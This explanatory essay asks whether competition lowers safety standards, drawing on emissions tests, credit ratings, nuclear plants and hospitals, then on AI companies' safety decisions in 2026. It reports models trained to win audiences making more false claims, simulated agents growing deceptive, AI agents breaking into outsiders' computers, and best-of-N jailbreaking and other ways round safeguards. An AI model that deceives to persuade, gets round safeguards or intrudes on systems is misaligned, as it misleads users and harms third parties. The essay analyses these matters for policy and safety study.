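The clearest evidence that competition can lower standards comes from car inspections. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions controls at a fixed price of about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. Garages earn far more from servicing cars than from testing them, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

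Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. About 7% of cars failed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, which means that about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had roughly three times that effect.

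Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates without watching mechanics at work, and garages with rivals might instead have done better repairs before the test. However, stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in the car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. The test let cars built before 2001 pass with two checks incomplete and newer cars with only one, so this trick was easier to use on older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and hardly changed that of newer ones. Newer cars fail less often anyway, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if mechanics were cheating.

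New garages responded most strongly to competition. In a garage's first year of testing, each nearby rival raised the garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, four times the effect at an established garage. Most new garages closed within two years, so they had little future business to lose.

All this happened under a regulator. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, less than 2% of the stations. The stricter test for newer cars seems to have prevented more cheating than the threat of losing a licence did.

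### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower pays for the rating and wants it to be high, while investors use it for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies reacted.

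Their ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. The estimate falls to one in nine after adjusting for each firm's finances and other characteristics. The ratings also became less informative. Firms with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a good one where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

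Becker and Milbourn think competition gave the rating agencies less reason to protect their reputations. An honest agency gives up some revenue now in return for future business, and that business is worth less if more rivals share it. Investors also learn slowly whether a rating was right, because many bonds run for 10 or 20 years.

The main weakness is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for example by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used a different adjustment for hidden differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. The evidence from credit ratings is therefore much less secure than the evidence from garages.

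*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* suggests that the effect of competition depends on who the rival is. From 2000 to 2016, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The effect may also depend on who pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly and whose forecasts prove right or wrong within months.

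### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious penalties from the regulator. Their workers also received less radiation. Electricity output at these plants rose by about 10 percentage points.

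A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when it shuts down. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a two-week shutdown of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $13 million in sales. A utility under price regulation could pass many of its costs on to customers, but an independent owner had to bear them, so the new owners had good reason to prevent the small accidents that lead to shutdowns.

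Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a replication by Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman published a reply in 2019. The safest conclusion is that the change to competitive markets did no visible harm to safety and may have improved it.

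Hausman attached two conditions to the result. The incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner could keep running it and lose nothing. It is also weaker when an owner expects to close a plant soon and so has less reason to repair it. Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown, which matters most to the public, and had to assume that this risk falls when smaller accidents become less common.

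### Airline profits and accidents

Competition might also reduce safety spending by lowering the profits that fund it, as can happen in Tsoy's model. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose studied the link between profits and safety at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and near-accidents, and the link was strongest for smaller carriers.

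Rose measured profits, which also fall when fuel prices rise or managers make mistakes, so the result is only indirect evidence about competition. Later data complicate the result further. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, the management researcher Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was near its profit target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which profits missed or beat the target. An airline just short of its target can reach it by cutting maintenance slightly, while one far below has less to gain from such a cut.

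Flying didn't become more dangerous when the United States opened its airlines to competition in 1978. A review for the American nuclear regulator, summarised in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, found that safety improved in the long run after both airlines and railways were deregulated. Aircraft were improving anyway, though, and deregulation freed airlines' fares and routes but left federal safety standards in place.

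The same thing may happen in business generally. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure committed less misconduct, spent more on safety, and had fewer injuries. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition, presumably because customers can punish a firm only if they can buy elsewhere. This evidence is broad, but it doesn't settle what happens when customers don't mind the misconduct, as with the emissions tests.

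### English hospitals under two pricing systems

The National Health Service (NHS), which provides most health care in England, has tried competition between hospitals twice, with different rules.

In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for local patients, at a time when little information about the quality of care was available. The government promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997, so *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage 2008) could compare the same hospitals under both policies. It measured competition by the number of other hospitals within 30 minutes' drive, and quality by how many heart-attack patients died. Competition was associated with shorter waiting times but more deaths, although an earlier study of the same market had found only a small effect on deaths. Buyers could easily see prices and waiting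 times but not death rates, so hospitals seem to have improved what buyers noticed and cut back on other parts of care.

In 2006 the government began letting patients choose their hospital and paid a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price and had to attract patients with better care. *Death by Market Power*, by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, found that this time competition saved lives. After the reform, patients were less likely to die in areas where hospitals had more rivals. They also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

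The main doubt is about the studies' measure of quality, the death rate among heart-attack patients. An ambulance usually takes these patients to a nearby hospital, so they don't choose one by its death rate. The studies therefore depend on the assumption that a hospital competing for other patients improves its emergency care too. In the medical journal *BMJ*, Bevan and Skellern reviewed the research and questioned whether it justified the government's plans to extend competition.

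Fixed prices don't guarantee good results. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else customers notice and want. Patients want good treatment, but the owner of a car that pollutes too much wants it to pass inspection, so when New York fixed the price of emissions tests, garages competed by being lenient.

### Language models trained to win an audience

A laboratory experiment can avoid the problem that competitive markets differ from others in many ways. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The model being trained wrote two versions from a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. Another AI model played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose a favourite. El and Zou then trained the first model on the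 winning version. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both versions.

They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task and had a third AI model look for false claims. These are the results for the second method:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
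| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, and both increased. All this happened even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

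El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes look large. The 14% rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches was about three more pitches in 1,024. Qwen's 189% rise in false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is harder to dismiss, but Llama's false posts fell by 29% on the same task. When the researchers described the audience only by facts such as age, income and education, misleading pitches and populism still increased. False claims in the election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

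The gains in persuasion seem real. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the result with the simulated customers. But those people never received the products. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the original description didn't mention. A real buyer who got a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, but the experiment had no returns, reviews or repeat purchases.

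The experiment also didn't vary the number of competitors. A monopolist that trained a model to sell as much as possible might get the same false claims. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer rewards a model for pleasing an audience that can't check the facts, and competition is only one reason a developer might do that.

Other simulations also found that models become less honest under competitive pressure, but not all found that dishonesty helped them compete. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that learned from repeated bidding contests became more deceptive, and honest strategies did worse. The contests did not include the long-term effects of reputation. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful content more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average, when their survival in a simulated market seemed to be at stake, yet the agents that behaved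 ethically earned more. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that developers can train for the opposite result. A fairly small model trained to keep markets stable and detect fraudulent sellers did better at these tasks than all the leading models in the comparison.

### When competition raises or lowers standards

The results from real markets look contradictory until one asks who wanted the safety and who could see it.

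| Market | Did the customer want it? | Could the customer see it? | Did a regulator enforce a minimum? | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches for shared flaws | Yes | Often | No | Faster patches |
| Browser patches | Yes | Hardly | No | Slower patches, up to a point |
| Emissions tests | No | Yes | Weakly | More cars passed |
| Credit ratings | Not the borrower, who paid | Investors could, years later | Weakly | Higher ratings, though disputed |
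| Nuclear plants | Yes, but couldn't choose by it | Hardly | Strongly | No worse, perhaps safer |
| Hospitals, negotiated prices | Yes | Hardly | Partly | More deaths, shorter waits |
| Hospitals, fixed prices | Yes | Partly | Partly | Fewer deaths |

Competition raised standards where customers wanted safety and could see at least some of it, and lowered them where customers preferred leniency or couldn't tell what they were getting. The nuclear plants are the exception, because electricity customers can't judge a reactor and the regulator did it for them. This pattern is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but there are too few markets to establish a general rule, and several of the entries are matters of judgement.

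If AI follows the same pattern, competition should reduce the mistakes customers notice, such as invented citations. Rare failures seem harder for customers to notice, like the heart-attack deaths of the 1990s. AI companies compete on price and speed, which any customer can measure, so they may be tempted to spend less on testing for faults that customers would discover only after months of use.

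Safeguards against misuse resemble the emissions test, because the customers they stop would prefer leniency and the harm falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. The evidence from garages also suggests that new AI companies will be the most lenient, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, because they need customers quickly and have less to lose. But many AI customers have no interest in misuse and would never notice the safeguard, whereas every driver wants to pass. Competition should therefore push AI companies towards leniency less strongly than it pushes garages, except in fields such as computer security, where ordinary work often looks like an attack.

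Garages and rating agencies both sell inspections, so their record is most relevant to the auditors that AI companies choose and pay. New York's experience suggests that making the test harder to manipulate helps more than occasionally punishing the testers. A regulator could also assign the auditors, so that AI companies could not choose lenient ones.

The nuclear result is the most encouraging for a dangerous technology, but it applies least well to AI. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every working plant and can order a reactor to close, while no AI regulator watches developers so closely. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several leading companies have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

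All these studies also measure harms common enough to count, such as late software patches, polluting cars and heart-attack deaths. A company can learn from such failures, and its customers can sometimes punish it for them. None can show how competition affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Hausman's assumption that small and large accidents become rarer together is plausible for a reactor, where the same poor maintenance can cause both. It is less plausible for AI, because a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes may also be more capable of helping an attacker.

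## What AI companies did when safety cost them sales or speed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

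People inside these companies clearly feel competitive pressure. Its effect on the companies' behavior is easier to judge from decisions in which a safety measure reduced sales or caused delays. In each case the company could drop the measure, find a way to get most of its benefit with less harm to sales or speed, or keep it and accept the lost sales or delay.

| Company and measure | What the measure cost | What the company did |
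|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: keeping business customers' data for 30 days | Sales to regulated firms | Made it cheaper |
| Anthropic: limits on who can use Mythos | Sales | Kept them |
| Anthropic: biology safeguards on Fable 5 | Refused work | Made them cheaper |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 | Refused work | Made them cheaper, dropped one restriction |
| OpenAI: limits on Astra's hacking abilities | Sales and interrupted work | Kept them |
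| Anthropic: promise to pause if safety fell behind | Possible future delay | Dropped it |
| Anthropic: later start for its next model | At least six weeks | Accepted the cost |
| Google: safety report at launch | Time | Published it late |
| Meta: limits on sexual role-play with chatbots | Users' attention | Loosened them, then restored some |
| xAI: limits on sexual images of real people | Use of a popular feature | Added them after governments stepped in |

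These cases aren't a random sample. A decision becomes public when a company announces it or a reporter finds out, so the list probably misses some safety cuts that were never made public.

### Anthropic's 30-day data rule

Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, a contract term under which Anthropic kept no copy of their prompts or Claude's answers. On 9 June 2026, the company ended this for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days, whether customers used Claude directly or through another company's cloud service. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out to buyers that the new rule overrode existing agreements.

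Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. A filter that keeps no record of past requests can't detect that the same customer has already failed 200 times.

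Anthropic tried to limit the loss of privacy. Its staff could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and a log recorded every time staff read one.

Many customers still couldn't accept the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their objections. A business that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read them. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the same issue, according to a headline in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

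In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) quotes this prediction and explains that the worry was justified because OpenAI previewed an alternative on 19 August. OpenAI's system looks for misuse across related requests while the customer keeps control of the data. OpenAI would receive a narrow warning signal but not the prompts or answers behind it.

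A day later Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers store the data themselves, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026). Anthropic announced the plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to customer pushback. Anthropic says it designed the change with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These accounts are compatible. Consulting that many companies takes more than two weeks, so customers' objections had probably prompted the work before OpenAI showed its own system. But once a rival offered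 regulated firms a way around the problem, Anthropic had little room to delay.

The new system entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how it works. The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated monitoring checks them there for patterns across requests. If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team to investigate. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

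### Whether the protection survived

Most of the monitoring stayed in place, at little cost. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and the customer pays its cloud provider for storage, which costs far less than losing a large bank as a customer would. A million conversations of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, which costs two or three dollars a month to store at Amazon's standard rate, plus fees for reading and moving the data.

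The change matters most when a warning arrives, because the customer's own staff now decide what to do about it. If a thief is using a bank's stolen password, or an AI agent has started breaking into the bank's databases, the bank will want to stop it. But if the customer is the attacker, it receives the warning about its own attack. The redesign therefore protects customers about as well as the old rule did, but may protect outsiders less well. Anthropic limits that danger by choosing which organisations are eligible, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals.

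The interim arrangement removed more safeguards. For about twelve weeks, eligible customers could use the models with neither the old 30-day record nor the new monitoring. Anthropic's filters still checked each request as it arrived, but the company had said that checking requests separately wasn't enough. Its September threat report, as Pogorelec recounts, described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Anthropic had called the data rule "essential" in August, but in September it suspended the rule for some of its largest customers before the replacement existed, and commercial pressure is the obvious explanation.

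The rule still applies to everyone else. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed 30-day retention as the default. It described zero data retention as a temporary option that Anthropic could withdraw, limited to eligible organisations' internal business uses. Customers who wanted no record at all didn't get that either. Before the launch, Popular AI objected that moving a compulsory copy isn't the same as having no copy, which will matter to a law firm that wants no record.

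### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1

Holding back Mythos cost Anthropic sales for longer. Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed the company in April, had strictly limited distribution until June, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone that month, but Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, has stayed limited to approved partners through two further updates. Anthropic kept this safety measure, although it may have lost fewer sales in those two months than one would expect, because expensive models have fewer buyers. Mythos Preview was the most expensive major model on the market, and Forrester put Fable 5's price at under half as much.

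In the June release, Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, so users couldn't tell when one had affected an answer. Visible safeguards take longer to build because they have to withstand people probing them for weaknesses, so hiding some let Anthropic ship quickly. Users objected, and within days the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then made the safeguards visible. The wish for speed had lowered the quality of a safety measure but not removed it, and customer complaints led the company to improve it.

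The United States then imposed export controls because of a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on 1 July with an extra classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

In September, Anthropic loosened the safeguards for its customers with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology triggered the biology safeguards 85% less often than when Fable 5 launched, and the average user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, triggered the cybersecurity safeguards about 60% less often per session.

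The biology figure looks like a gain in accuracy, because it covers only questions that Anthropic never meant to block and the model still passes life-science research questions to the weaker Opus models.

The cybersecurity safeguards interrupt 60% fewer sessions partly because Anthropic corrected some mistakes and partly because it now lets people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write the code that exploits them. The announcement doesn't give separate figures for the two causes. In one passage it describes the whole 60% as a cut in false positives, but some of those interruptions stopped requests that the old rule was designed to stop.

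Attackers can use such searches too, so dropping this restriction removed some protection. The change is at least consistent with Daniela Amodei's statement in the spring that Anthropic wanted time to get flaws patched before everyone had the tool. By September, defenders had had five months. Anthropic also reported that neither its own tests nor those of outside firms had found a critical way around the new safeguards. Those results are encouraging about the remaining restrictions, but they can't show whether Anthropic was right to lift this one.

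In the same release, Anthropic loosened the safeguards that annoyed ordinary customers but tightened one that mainly hurts competitors, a pattern Thompson had already noticed in June. The tighter safeguard makes it harder for rivals to distil Claude. Distillation is a safety risk, since the copy may have no safeguards, but it also lets rivals take Anthropic's business. Even then, the company exempted existing accounts for the time being to avoid disrupting their work.

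### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI announced restrictions on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the same day Anthropic relaxed its rules. OpenAI would soon release the model broadly, but only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first, because it had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

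The recent histories of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to explain their different directions better than competition does. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing for the same business customers, so competition alone should have moved them the same way. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, when Anthropic saw no need to. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it admitted were too broad, so it had more to relax. The two companies may have been approaching the same level of caution from opposite sides.

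### Promises to slow down or stop

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines the "critical" level. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

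There is a decent safety argument for the clause. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops ten attacks a year while no other model can help the attackers. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without a filter, and nine of the ten attackers switch to it, OpenAI's filter stops only one attack at the same cost as before. But the clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the conditions had been met, while it was losing customers to that rival.

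Anthropic went further in February 2026. The third version of its responsible scaling policy removed a commitment, dating from 2023, to pause if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. Kaplan's explanation, that competitors were "blazing ahead", is almost exactly what the race models predict. According to Time magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

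This is the clearest case of a company dropping a safety measure because of competition, since an executive gave competition as the reason. How much safety was lost is less clear. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until it comes close to having to keep it, and no one can know whether Anthropic would have kept this one. But rivals and regulators have a better idea of what to expect when a promise is in writing, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model were less willing to hold back when they couldn't see what their rivals were doing.

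### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, posted a list of nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's answer.

Four of Calvin's items concern Anthropic's speed. The company had deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house team designing chips. It was also spending heavily on computing to accelerate AI research, and Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Two more items are that Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from its policies and had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses new models internally.

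Calvin's last three examples are about what Anthropic told other people. The company wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' computers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later backed away from that explanation. After the White House accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also cited the company's leaked bill.

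Amodei thanked Calvin and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He said the first four items were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and he defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He argued that many of Calvin's complaints followed from the race to the top, which he said works far better when the company leading it is at the frontier.

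Amodei then gave his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money in the past year. The company had backed California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the Defense Department. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models after worrying results in trials, and had seen and blocked possible attempts to use them for weapons. He thought these choices far outweighed Calvin's list.

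Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei lists were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. A larger problem is that Amodei's and Calvin's lists cover different kinds of sacrifice. Amodei shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Calvin's strongest examples are about giving up speed, and Amodei mostly defends Anthropic's choice not to do that. A firm that believes it must stay at the frontier to do any good can give up a lot of money and still be unable to slow down, because falling behind would defeat its purpose as well as hurt its business.

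### Anthropic's six-week delay

A month later Anthropic did delay its next model. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to other projects, including alignment.

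Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, because if Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, it gave up almost half its lead.

The delay does much less to postpone the dangers. Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff and its existing models keep finding better methods, which the next model will benefit from when training starts.

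Those two to three days fairly measure how much the delay slows AI down, but not how well it serves the purpose Anthropic gave for it. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the model's weights even if the model's abilities arrived on the original date. The value of the delay therefore depends on what Anthropic does with the time, which outsiders can't yet see.

Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the delay was real. One asked in the comments whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. The transfer of staff makes it less likely that the pause was entirely fake, but a company with several models in progress can always schedule a pause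 for a convenient time.

Amodei announced a second measure as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. The time lost depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If the speedup is 20%, two weeks of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait loses 2.3 days. Over six generations, the total loss would be two weeks, or six weeks if each model doubled the speed of research.

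| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
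| 60-day wait throughout | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026) produced the last two estimates with the same forecasting model, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that waiting has so little effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures depend on one group's uncertain picture of how AI will speed up its own development, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

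Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will accept 14 days when its rivals accept none. He evidently thinks the right wait is at least four times as long as the one his company will accept alone. Chief executives rarely put such a precise figure on what a common rule would change. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too inadequate for words, since he thinks the whole race should stop.

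Anthropic chose the length of its delay and the standard it has to meet, and it can end the 14-day experiment at any time. The delay went further than its February policy required, but a rival can't rely on Anthropic to do the same again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised this problem in September, after earlier temporary changes of pace, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

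### Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Google's clearest lapse was releasing an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google said it had tested the model and would publish the card once the product was generally available. A short version appeared about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking international commitments on safety. Google had apparently done the tests, so it delayed disclosure more than safety work, but people who used the model in those weeks had to trust Google's statement that it had been tested.

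The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed Meta's staff to loosen restrictions on the company's chatbots to make them more engaging, and had said he didn't want to miss out as he had with Snapchat and TikTok. The changes included an exception that allowed explicit content in romantic role-play. Meta disputed that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. After the newspaper shared its findings, the company stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main chatbot for sexual role-play. If the report is accurate, Meta weakened a safeguard because it feared losing to rivals, then restored part of it because of bad publicity.

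xAI kept a permissive product until governments intervened. Around the start of 2026, people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, from ordinary photographs. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office criticised as turning an unlawful service into a premium one. Within a week, with investigations open in Britain and California and with Grok blocked in Indonesia and Malaysia, the company said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The customers wanted the images and the victims were outsiders, so this is what the decision rule predicts. The safeguard arrived when the expected penalties rose.

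The evidence on Chinese developers is thinner because they disclose less about their decisions. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, published tests of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, the safest of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre has an interest in making American models look good, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to bias.

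DeepSeek's researchers reported that their R1 model was considerably safer with the filter that the company runs on its own service. People who download the model can run it without any filter. A company can therefore gain users by giving a model away but lose control over its safety. DeepSeek may never have planned stronger safeguards, so this isn't evidence that it removed any to win users. If an open model like R1 reaches the high-risk level in OpenAI's policy, it will meet the first condition of the clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements.

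## What customers, investors and governments have rewarded

Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic is the most closely associated with safety, and it has been a huge commercial success. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) covers its revenue up to June 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the next three months.

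| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion |

Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI among businesses. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks which AI suppliers its American clients pay. By its count, Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An analysts' note cited in CFi.CN's *Anthropic缓存降价拖累增速 企业份额反超OpenAI* (2026) puts Anthropic's latest share of paying businesses at 44.8%. The note also puts its share of what companies spend on connecting their own software to AI models at 55%. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Prioritizes Safety, Leads Enterprise AI Race* reports 40% for late 2025. The 55% comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture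 capital firm that owns part of Anthropic.

### Safety, coding or price

A company can talk about safety and prosper, but customers may have bought Claude for other reasons. Anthropic already had its reputation for safety in 2023, when it sold $41 million worth of AI. In 2025 it sold 112 times as much. Its reputation hardly changed in between, so it can't explain that growth by itself. Over the same period, Anthropic's models became much better at writing code.

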